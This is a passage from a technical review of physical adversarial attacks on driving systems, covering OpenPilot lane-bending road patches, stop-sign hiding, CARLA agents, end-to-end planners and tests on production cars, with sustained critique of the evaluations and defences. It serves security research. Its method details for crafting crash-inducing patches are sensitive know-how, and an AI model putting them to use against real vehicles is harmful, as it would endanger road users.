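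Raising this sum bends the path left, and lowering it bends the path right. A separate penalty keeps the pattern faint. The network outputs points along each lane line rather than a curve, so the attack fits a polynomial to them by least squares. The fitted coefficients are a fixed matrix times the points, so this step is easy to differentiate.

The real controller still runs in the forward pass, because its steering angles determine the later frames. The surrogate supplies only the direction in which to change the patch. For each frame, the program computes the gradient for the visible part of the patch and maps it to the bird's-eye view. It then averages the gradients over all frames, giving more weight to frames where the patch covers more pixels. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't the true gradient, because the method approximates the derivative of the warp.

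The average also leaves out the vehicle's motion, so the attack is a rollout with the states held constant. The car's reaction to the current patch affects the frames but not the gradient.

### Eighty replayed scenarios

The main test used 40 ten-second clips of human driving in California, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip, Sato and colleagues made one patch to pull the car left and another to pull it right. A patch succeeded if it moved the car by 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances bring the side of the car to the lane line, and 2.5 seconds is the researchers' figure for a driver's average reaction time.

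The faintest patterns succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios and two stronger versions in all of them. The average time to success was about 0.9 seconds, not far above the 0.7 seconds that the formula gives for a local road at 45 miles per hour. Patches made for two older versions of the lane detector succeeded in 90% and 100% of scenarios. Patches made for one version of the detector succeeded against another 63% of the time on average.

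These tests are closed loop, but they use the same warped frames and bicycle model as the optimisation, so a mistake in either would go unnoticed. Sato and colleagues checked part of this by adding random errors to the car's position at every control step. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the car was typically a metre from its expected position. Random errors partly cancel, though, so a constant error, such as a car that always steers more slowly than the model, could lower the success rate more.

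The criterion for local roads, a drift of 0.285 metres, is also fairly easy to meet. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of misleading road conditions such as tyre marks, applied it to OpenPilot in a simulator, and road damage met it in 92.31% of frames. Meeting the criterion is therefore poor evidence that the optimisation worked, unless weaker patterns fail to meet it in the same scenes. Sato and colleagues did compare their patches with two alternatives.

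| Attack | 12 m patch | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | 66.25% | 82.50% | 90.75% | 100% |
| Single-frame EOT | 0% | 8.75% | 21.25% | 50.00% |
| Straight white line | 2.50% | 13.75% | 31.25% | 53.75% |

The single-frame EOT attack uses one recorded frame and averages the same lane-bending objective over random shifts of the patch within the lane and random turns of up to 5.8 degrees. Sato and colleagues repeated the attack for every frame that showed the whole patch, usually the first four, and kept the best result.

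The Dirty Road Patch study attributes its attack's advantage over single-frame EOT to modelling the car's reaction. But the attack also uses the whole sequence of frames, while optimising on one early frame leaves out the views from a car already driving over the patch. The study did not run EOT on all the recorded frames without the bicycle model, a comparison that would have separated the two effects. The number and variety of frames may explain much of the gap, since the noisy recordings that helped Yang and colleagues involved no model of feedback.

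Single-frame EOT was also a weak baseline. A plain white line, its position chosen by trying every option, did better at all four lengths. The table is good evidence that the full method works and that merely putting a pattern on the road is not enough, but we can't tell from it how much the feedback model contributes.

### Printed roads, a full simulator and a real car

Sato and colleagues ran three more experiments to test the parts that the replay leaves out, but none covers the whole chain from a physical patch to a moving car.

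To check that the patch still worked when printed and photographed, it was placed on a 1:12 scale paper road and viewed through OpenPilot's own camera on a tripod. OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left with the printed patch, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted digitally, and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The patch still produced more than 20 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, and more than 23 degrees from 45 camera positions.

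The pattern clearly survives printing and image capture. But the camera was stationary, so this was an open-loop test of single views. A fixed camera can also give the recurrent lane detector the same view for any length of time, whereas a car at 45 miles per hour moves a metre between frames.

The second experiment used LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own graphics and physics, and the older OpenPilot version 0.6.6. One scene had a barrier beside a highway and the other had a truck in the opposite lane of a local road. With the patch, the car hit the barrier or the truck in every run, after an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, it never strayed by more than about 2 centimetres. The text describes 10 repeats from each of 18 starting positions, but the results table gives 100 runs per scene, so the number of runs is unclear.

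The simulator test is the strongest closed-loop evidence in the study because it does not use the replay's warped frames or bicycle model. However, it covers only two scenes, and its patch was 70 metres long, almost twice the length of the longest one in the replay.

In the third experiment, Sato and colleagues drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence of wrong outputs recorded in the simulator, rather than placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attacked runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

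The experiment shows that errors of this kind can steer a real car off course, and that the car's other safety features did not prevent the collisions. It is not evidence that a patch would cause those errors on a real road. The recorded outputs were also fixed in advance, whereas a working lane detector would have responded to the car's new position, which could have reduced or increased the error. Sato and colleagues list the lack of an end-to-end test among their limitations.

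### Slowing down and trusting the lane lines less

Sato and colleagues tested five simple filters on the camera image as defences, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the patches still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

A more promising defence changes how the car drives when its lane detection is uncertain. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues observed that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply as the car approaches a patch. When this happens, the original planner relies more on a path that the network predicts directly, but the patch bends that path too.

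In their version, low confidence triggers a second network that estimates the error of every point on the lane lines. The estimate combines the error that the network itself predicts with the spread of 20 runs in which random units are switched off. The planner moves both lane lines inwards by the estimated error and gives more weight to the less uncertain line. If the left line is three times as uncertain as the right, for example, it gets a quarter of the weight. The final path is

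$$c\, p_{\text{original}} + (1 - c)\, p_{\text{cautious}}$$

where $c$ is the confidence score, so a less confident system relies more on the cautious path. The car also brakes, and it reuses the most confident lane lines from the last 0.35 seconds.

On replayed highway frames, the modification reduced a deviation of more than 1.5 metres by about 66.8%. In closed-loop simulation with LGSVL, the original system drifted by 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the modified one by 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. A car that drifts 0.4 metres stays within a wide highway lane but exceeds the 0.285 metres available on the narrow local roads in the earlier tests.

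Jiao and colleagues tested their defence with patches designed for the original system. An attacker who knew about the defence could add the confidence score to the objective and optimise a patch to bend the predicted lane while keeping confidence high. The score has a gradient because it comes from a neural network, and the attacker could use EOT to average over the randomly switched-off units. The attacks on random classifiers give reason to expect that the defence would help less against such an attacker.

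### The software has since changed

The system that Sato and colleagues attacked is out of date. Its developer, comma.ai, says in its notes on *openpilot 0.11* that the models it has shipped since 2021 do not use lane lines to plan the car's path. The network still detects lane lines, but mainly for the display. The company has also replaced the old steering controller. According to *openpilot 0.10*, it first moved the controller out of the car and into the training process, then replaced it there with a learned model of driving.

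The networks have also grown, from roughly 3.8 million parameters in the 2019 lane detector to about 380 million in the recent production model described in *Lao Siji* (2026). The success rates from 2020 therefore can't be applied to current versions. The attack remains useful as a method, and *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) uses it to create difficult scenarios for comparing lane detectors.

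It is unclear whether the new design is safer. An objective that bends lane lines now has little effect, and comma.ai trains its model to recover from random steering errors. But random errors are milder than ones an attacker chooses. Because the network outputs the driving plan directly, an attacker also no longer has to work around the non-differentiable controller that forced Sato and colleagues to use a surrogate.

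Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested the later version 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. They changed the network's desired curvature by 3% whenever the car crossed the place where a patch would be, instead of drawing a patch. All 120 runs without safety intervention ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. These runs show what happens if a patch succeeds, but they did not test whether a patch can fool the newer network.

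Their tests with a simulated driver are more informative about the 2.5-second criterion. A driver who reacted 2.5 seconds after a warning sign, such as coming too close to a lane line, prevented 48% of these accidents, and one who reacted after 1 second prevented 78%. An attentive driver may therefore have a fair chance of recovering from an attack that needs more time than the Dirty Road Patch.

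### Rectangles composited onto recorded drives

In 2020, Yang and colleagues had already attacked a system with no separate controller, the driving network supplied with CARLA. This network turns camera images directly into steering angles, so they could differentiate the steering angle with respect to the pattern. They optimised the pattern offline over the four recorded drives described earlier. During the attack, the coloured rectangles stay fixed on the road and do not change in response to the car.

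The compositing step works much like the linear renderer for textures. A rectangle of colour $x$ appears in a frame as $Cx + b$, where the matrix $C$ and the vector $b$ come from calibration runs with a road surface painted in known colours. A separate calibration gives the perspective for every frame. Moving a rectangle's edge makes pixels jump from road to paint, so this is the one step without a usable gradient. Yang and colleagues use a finite difference here. For each shape parameter, they draw the frame at two nearby values and treat the picture as changing linearly between them.

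The objective is the absolute value of the sum of the changes in steering angle over a drive. Errors to the left and right cancel, so the search favours a steady push in one direction. This suits a moving vehicle because its sideways movement builds up over many frames.

The closed-loop tests used only stretches of road that the network normally drove without a fault. Yang and colleagues measured penalty points in traffic as well as the deviation, such as 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. Patterns of five rectangles averaged 7.43 points, compared with 4.70 for patterns found by Bayesian optimisation. The gap was widest where the car only had to go straight, with averages of 6.20 and 1.66.

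They had optimised the patterns for clear weather at noon. The average fell to between 5.5 and 5.7 points in cloud, rain and evening sun, so the patterns lost about a quarter of their effect in conditions outside $T$. The recordings and the final tests came from the same simulator, so the results don't show how well the calibrated colours and perspective would match a real road.

### Choosing among prepared patches during the drive

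*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that shows patches on a screen at the back of a car in front of the target and changes them as the target moves. Unlike a painted road, the patches can be adjusted if the target corrects its course. The aim is to lead the target along a different route, not to make it crash.

The offline part produces five patches, meant to make the target steer 18 or 6 degrees to either side or go straight ahead. Each solves

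$$\min_{\delta} \; \max_{\delta_b,\, \delta_s} \; L(\delta, \delta_b, \delta_s)$$

where $\delta$ is the patch and $L$ is low when the driving model plans the intended movement. The perturbation $\delta_b$ changes the rest of the image and $\delta_s$ changes other inputs, such as navigation signals, both within limits. The search repeatedly improves the patch and occasionally makes the surroundings less favourable to it. It also draws recorded frames at random, which Sun and colleagues compare to EOT, although they used only six frames for each steering direction.

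No rollout enters this optimisation. Feedback comes in only during the drive, when a camera on the front car estimates how far the target is from the desired route, $l$, and how far its heading is off, $\Delta\theta$. A simple rule computes the steering correction

$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

with fixed coefficients $k_l$ and $k_\theta$, and the screen shows the patch whose steering angle is closest. The attacker therefore doesn't have to predict the target's reaction in advance. If one patch turns the car too little, the measured error grows and the rule selects a stronger patch.

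Sun and colleagues tested the complete attack in CARLA on two driving models, SimLingo, which includes a language model, and the smaller TCP. An attack succeeded if the target came within 6 metres of a chosen destination. With each model, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes. Success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction to 20 of 26 on routes with three. Some attempts failed because the simulator software crashed.

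The individual patches were less reliable than the route results suggest. After a change of patch, the steering moved in the intended direction about 73% of the time with SimLingo and 78% with TCP, compared with the roughly 50% that chance alone might give. Repeated correction can compensate for such errors. Sun and colleagues report no runs with a blank or random screen, and none with a single fixed patch. Some driving models may tend to follow a car in front anyway, so without these comparisons the results do not show how much the patches or the online selection contributed.

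On one route, they also varied the weather and light, and the target followed the whole route in 11 of 14 conditions. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of the other conditions, and in the third, low sun reflected off the front car and changed the patch's colours. A defence that smooths image regions with unusually sharp detail lowered the number of successful one-junction routes with TCP from 13 of 14 to 9. In the four additional failures, the target still covered 98% to 99% of the route before drifting away, so the defence weakened the attack less than the drop in success rate implies.

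The physical test used two small model cars indoors. A phone served as the screen, and TCP steered the car behind. In one room, the average steering angle was 20.5 degrees to the left with the left patch, 5.3 degrees to the left with the straight patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right patch. In the other, the right patch gave 10 degrees to the right and the straight patch almost zero. The car behind moved in response to what its camera saw, so this was a closed-loop test of the patches themselves. But the phone showed them in a preset order, and the rule that chooses a patch from the target's movements has been tested only in simulation.

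## Measurements of complete driving systems in simulators

A car can stop correctly at a stop sign even if its detector misses the sign in most frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect with three published attacks: the RP2 stickers and two later patterns, SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs and filmed them from the viewpoint of a car approaching in its lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided the approach into nine distance ranges and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each.

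The driving took place in the LGSVL simulator, without the printed patterns. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the stop sign, and a program randomly dropped that detection at the rate measured for the car's current distance. A standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot then decided when to brake. Each combination of attack, detector and speed was run ten times from different starting positions.

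The table gives the average miss rate over the nine ranges. Wang and colleagues report the figures for altered signs, and the figures for ordinary signs come from averaging their measurements in the same way.

| Detector and attack | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed | Runs past the stop line at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44% | 53% | 0% |
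| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Against the three YOLO detectors, the attacks had component-level success rates of 41% to 71% but a system-level success rate of zero. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could brake in time, about 15 metres from the line at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey of attacks on driving systems, also found little effect in a system-level test and attributed this mainly to the tracker.

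A second reason is that YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, so the attack scored nearly perfect success at five of the nine ranges, where the detector missed the sign anyway. The attack's stickers raised the average miss rate by only 5 percentage points. Much of the gap between the component and system results in this experiment therefore comes from a component score that made a weak attack look strong.

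The zero violation rates also depend on the car's braking. In a separate test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues reduced the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 metres per second squared, which lengthens the braking distance from about 20 metres to 36. The original FTE attack on YOLOv5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Some of these violations might have happened with an ordinary sign too, because YOLOv5 detected an ordinary sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 metres and in none beyond that.

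### How often each sign size occurs

Wang and colleagues trace part of the failure to the transformation distribution. Earlier attacks drew the sign's apparent size uniformly from a range, but a camera on a car approaching at constant speed records the sign at small sizes far more often than at large ones.

The derivation needs only a pinhole camera. Let $L$ be the sign's real width, $D$ its distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $s$ the sign's width in the image. By similar triangles,

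$$\frac{s}{f} = \frac{L}{D}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{fL}{s}$$

Suppose the car starts at distance $D_0$, drives at speed $v$ and records $\eta$ frames per second. By the time the sign has grown to size $s$, the car has covered $D_0 - fL/s$, and the number of frames recorded is

$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right)$$

The derivative gives the number of frames per unit of size:

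$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\, s^2}$$

As a car approaches a sign, the number of frames in which the sign is $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, so a width of 30 pixels is nine times as common as a width of 90. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 0.75 metres wide, the car must drive about 81 centimetres for the sign to grow from 30 to 31 pixels, but about 9 centimetres for it to grow from 90 to 91. Speed, frame rate, lens and sign width change the total number of frames but not these proportions. Wang and colleagues recorded the sizes in 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph and got a distribution of the same shape.

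The difference is large over the ranges that attackers use. If sign widths run from 30 to 416 pixels, the sign is wider than 90 pixels in 84% of uniform samples and in 28% of the frames of a real approach.

A fixed distribution can be accurate here even though the system is closed loop. While the attack works, the car does not brake, so it keeps its speed and path and the formula continues to hold. This does not apply to a lane-keeping attack, which changes the camera's path when it succeeds.

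### The distances that still affect braking

Matching the frequency of frames does not guarantee that the car will fail to stop at the line, because hiding the sign helps the attacker only at some distances. Once the car is too close to stop, detecting the sign cannot prevent the violation. With the example camera, a car that needs 20 metres to stop reaches this point when the sign is 37.5 pixels wide. Hiding the sign also does not help when the car is so far away that the detector would miss an ordinary sign anyway.

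Second, Wang and colleagues therefore sampled only sizes between these two limits. A narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a purely simulated test of RP2, a pattern optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 68% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and 81% between 15 and 20 metres. A pattern optimised for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 0% and 1% of frames at the same distances, although it did much better at less than 5 metres, where success no longer matters.

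They then tested the two changes separately and together. The table shows the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | $1/s^2$ sizes only | Braking range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
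| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

On average, the first change added 20 percentage points, the second 28 and the two together about 70, but the gains were uneven. All of the first change's benefit came from two rows, and most of it from YOLOv2, which could detect an ordinary sign only from 20 metres, so the attack had to work over only a short stretch of road. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph represents a single run and required an extra penalty on rough textures.

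Combining the two changes improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains, and this was also true at the detector. Within the critical range, YOLOv5's miss rate was 27% with the original attack, 30% and 36% with each change alone, and 57% with both.

The comparison leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues say they included only cases in which the car never passed an ordinary sign, yet their main results report zero such violations for all three omitted combinations. These zeros are therefore hard to interpret.

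### Ten runs and independent misses

If none of ten runs has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, and if all ten do, it could be as low as 74%. Ten runs are therefore enough to separate most of the original attacks from the improved ones, but not to rank the improved ones. More runs would not have reduced the larger uncertainty, because every run reused miss rates from the same printed signs, filmed on sunny days.

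The random dropping is a bigger weakness because it treats each frame as a separate draw, while trackers respond to runs of frames. In one of the settings Wang and colleagues tested, the tracker starts to track a sign after four consecutive detections and drops it after 40 consecutive misses.

Suppose a pattern hides the sign in 90% of 40 frames, and the tracker registers a sign only after four detections in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens in only about 0.3% of approaches, but if the four detections are in neighbouring frames, the tracker always registers the sign. For a sign that the car is already tracking, assuming independence instead understates the attack, because forty independent misses in a row have a probability of 1.5% and clustering would make such a run more likely.

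Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so real misses probably cluster. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, the car travels 31 metres in 40 frames, which leaves little room to make the tracker drop a sign before the braking point. The improved attacks must therefore mostly prevent tracking from starting, and the independent draws are likely to overstate their success. Replaying the recorded sequences of hits and misses would have avoided this problem.

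The finding that published attacks have no system-level effect does not hold for pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a T-shirt pattern pasted digitally into real video. The original pattern already led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the two changes raised this to 82%. Against YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, both versions caused a collision in every run.

### Agents that replace their model's steering

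Trackers and other components can compensate for a detector's errors. Many driving agents have no separate detector and instead use a network to predict a path or a driving command, but other modules can still change what the vehicle does. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for simulated driving. They left the agents' code unchanged for the main tests and measured the attacks' success by the competition's criteria, such as whether the vehicle left its lane or failed to finish the route.

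The researchers knew the weights of each agent's image model but had no access to its other modules. For each location, they recorded several drives without a patch and optimised the patch's pattern over those frames, with small random changes in colour and blur. This is the fixed-distribution method, but they tested the resulting patches in closed loop.

| Agent | Stopping attack | Steering attack | Module that prevented wrong steering |
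|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Predicted direction changed, car stayed on course | GPS rule |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Predicted direction changed, car stayed on course | GPS rule, and probably the low-level controller |
| Rails | Car stopped | No result reported | – |

The stopping attack worked on all three agents at one straight stretch of road. For TCP, the result was the same in three trials, and neither random noise nor a pattern optimised without the corrections for lighting and colour stopped the car. These controls rule out the possibility that any strange object on the road would stop it. But Wong and colleagues switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which had bleached its colours in daylight, so the test left out one of the main difficulties of a physical attack.

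Steering was harder to attack. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow. If those points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule discards the predicted direction and steers towards the target. The patches bent TCP's predicted path, both on a straight road and at a turn, but the car still steered along the route. When Wong and colleagues disabled the rule, the same patches made the car leave its lane. They calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

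With NEAT, the patch failed even with the rule disabled. The researchers suspect that the PID controller, a standard feedback controller that converts the planned path into steering and throttle, blocked the patch's effect. But when they disabled the rule and replaced the model's prediction with a constant wrong direction, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The patch's effect on the prediction was therefore probably too weak or too brief.

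These rules correct the car's direction but not its decision to stop, which may be why stopping attacks transferred so easily between agents. A steering attack on Rails would have been informative, because Rails' model outputs driving commands directly and uses no GPS targets. The study covers only two locations, so it is better evidence that such modules can defeat an attack than of how often they do.

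Sun and colleagues did steer TCP, but they kept correcting the patch during the drive, whereas Wong and colleagues used fixed patterns. These corrections could explain part of the difference in results. The software could also have contributed, because the two studies ran TCP in different versions of CARLA and on different benchmarks, and a GPS rule may not have been active in both.

### Patterns that stay in view

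Whether a detection error makes a car brake can depend on how long the pattern stays visible. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used EOT to make a picture of a flower that detectors mistake for a stop sign. They optimised it on YOLOv5 with random changes of size, position, rotation and distortion, then tested it in CARLA on a different system, the driving agent Transfuser++. CARLA rendered the pattern as part of the scene and the agent controlled the car, so this was a closed-loop test of a simulated physical attack.

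When the pattern covered the face of a simulated stop sign, the car stopped much as it would for a real one. The attack failed in all ten runs when the pattern was on a single pedestrian's clothing, even though the pattern made the perception model more likely to report stop signs. Enlarging the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a stop sign made the attack work, so the pattern's apparent size was one limit.

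Splitting a larger pattern between two stationary pedestrians still never stopped the car. When the two walked in the same direction as a slow-moving car and stayed in its view, the car stopped completely in up to 50% of runs. If that means five runs out of ten, the true rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Even so, this difference fits the results for trackers, where an error matters only if it lasts.

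It also shows a limit of the usual EOT objective, which doesn't account for how long each view lasts. The random transformations in $T$ made the pattern work at many sizes and angles, but the walking pedestrians changed the duration of each view without changing the pattern.

### End-to-end planners in 2026

Recent planners use a single network to turn camera images into a path, with no separate tracker to filter out errors. *Off the Rails* attacks four of them. Each planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score. To compute gradients, the attack replaces that choice with a differentiable approximation.

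The NAVSIM benchmark does not react to the vehicle, and its full title, as cited in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), includes the term "non-reactive". It scores only the path that the planner proposes for each recorded scene, so a bad path counts as a collision even if the planner would have corrected it a moment later.

Digital noise that changed each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 levels out of 255 produced collision rates of 26% to 51%, compared with 1% to 11% on clean images. The attacker computed new noise for every frame. A single patch, optimised with EOT for all the frames, had a much smaller effect.

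| Planner | Collisions without a patch | With a random patch | With the optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patch caused almost no extra collisions, which makes these figures easier to trust. It also casts doubt on the study's separate "attack success rate", which was 42% to 55% for the random patch and 51% to 69% for the optimised one. The patch attack drew only one random transformation per step, so a more thorough search might do better. On the other hand, the patch was pasted directly into the images, so it was not weakened by printing or by a camera.

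There is direct evidence from the planner DiffusionDrive that open-loop results can mislead. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports training it on dangerous traffic situations, without adversarial patches. One set of training scenes gave the lowest collision rate in an open-loop replay of adversarial traffic. In a closed-loop test, however, the planner trained on those scenes had a collision rate of 38.8%, compared with 37.5% for the original planner. Training on scenes designed around the planner's own weaknesses lowered the rate to 19.2%.

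*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He et al., 2026) compared six attacks on SimLingo in open-loop and closed-loop tests. All six were digital attacks that altered the camera image directly. The open-loop column gives the share of daytime images for which the predicted path was unsafe. The other columns come from ten closed-loop routes in CARLA, on which the attacker altered one frame in ten.

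| Attack | Unsafe paths, open loop | Route completed, closed loop | Average collisions | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95% | 23% | 2.4 | 16% |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 87% | 17% | 1.5 | 40% |
| One-step gradient | 79% | 42% | 2.7 | 15% |
| PerC-AL, based on colour perception | 71% | 11% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Diffusion-based | 60% | 5% | 0.6 | 19% |
| NCF, natural-looking recolouring | 32% | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |

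Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route. The recolouring attack was the weakest in open loop, yet it was the only one that prevented any progress, leaving the car stuck on all ten routes. The closed-loop ranking of attacks by route completion is nearly the reverse of the open-loop ranking, but the ranking by collisions largely agrees with it, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. "System-level success" is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacker's goal is specified.

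Ten routes are too few to rank attacks with similar scores, and the attacks also differed in how visibly they changed the images. Adversarial Flow Matching took nearly 7 seconds to alter one frame, which is far too slow for a moving car. The attacker would need access to the camera feed, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a printed pattern could do.

A closed-loop test must also separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation between runs. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models on 50 recorded scenes in a simulator that reacts to the vehicle. They digitally altered the written instruction at each step, randomly corrupting its spelling, capitals or word order without searching for the most harmful version. They measured how much further the car strayed from the recorded human path than it did in a clean run,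 and counted the attack as successful if the average excess was above a threshold for long enough.

By this measure, the corrupted text disturbed the car's path in up to 72% of cases. Requiring a sustained error is sensible for the same reason that trackers ignore isolated misses. But scoring a run by its worst stretch also picks up chance differences, so two clean runs in a noisy simulator could differ enough to pass the threshold. Scoring one clean run against another would show how much of the 72% is due to the attack.

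## Tests with real vehicles, robots and commercial products

Most of the closed-loop tests so far ran in simulators, and the attacker often knew the target's weights. Makers of commercial cars and drones usually keep their models secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from another model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test, reports that printed signs made without access to the target consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car. Because the test covered only one car, it is weak evidence about others on the market.

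### Sign recognition in four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They used three attacks that hide signs, RP2, SIB and FTE, because in earlier work all three had fooled models they weren't optimised on. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the attacks and optimised each one on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove the cars past the printed patterns at 5 mph on a closed site. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

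One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Six patterns for each sign gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and Wang and colleagues tested each three times. Two combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 always failed, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

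Both successful attacks used the stop sign and fooled the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for these two attacks. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had once fooled an unnamed car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. Transfer rates between research models were evidently a poor guide to which attack would work on a commercial product.

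The patterns were physically present and the cars' internals were unknown, but the loop was open because a person drove and the display did not affect the car's motion. For a single combination, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The 28 failed combinations are stronger evidence together, because if each had a true success rate of 10% and the runs were independent, the probability of all 84 runs failing would be only about 1 in 7,000.

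The results may also depend on how the attacks were rebuilt. In a separate outdoor measurement, the SIB pattern hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. In the 2023 stop-sign experiments, by several of the same researchers, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in most frames at that distance. Versions of one attack can differ this much, so the failures on the four cars don't show that every version would fail.

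Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

Trackers helped cars stop at altered signs in the earlier simulations, but trackers typically drop an object within about 3 seconds after it disappears. Wang and colleagues found that production cars can retain a sign for longer. They showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

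This kind of memory makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to register a sign during its approach, and the attack works with probability $p$ at each one. A hiding attack has to work every time, while a false sign has to work only once:

$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign registered}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the probabilities are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues use a version of this formula with a different $p$ for each distance range. They set $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign.

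Wang and colleagues applied the formula to printed signs filmed outdoors and run through known detectors. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated system-level success was only 6.6%. SIB's hiding pattern worked in about three times the share of frames that its false sign did, yet the false sign had the higher system-level success, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The gap was wider on unfamiliar detectors, at 64.2% against 12.4%. These system-level figures are calculated, and they did not test false signs on the four cars.

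The formula probably overstates how hard hiding is when the car brakes automatically. It treats the chances as independent, but real misses tend to cluster. It also counts detections in the last 10 metres, which would update a display but come too late to stop a car travelling at 25 mph. SIB's lowest success rate, 56.6%, was between 5 and 10 metres.

At 5 mph a car has six times as many chances to detect a sign as at 30 mph, so the slow drives were a severe test for an attack meant to hide the sign.

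Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed, but their test results give little support for this. The only car that was fooled had the long memory, and the only car without it resisted all six patterns. Poor transfer to an unknown detector is a simpler explanation.

### Drones that follow a person

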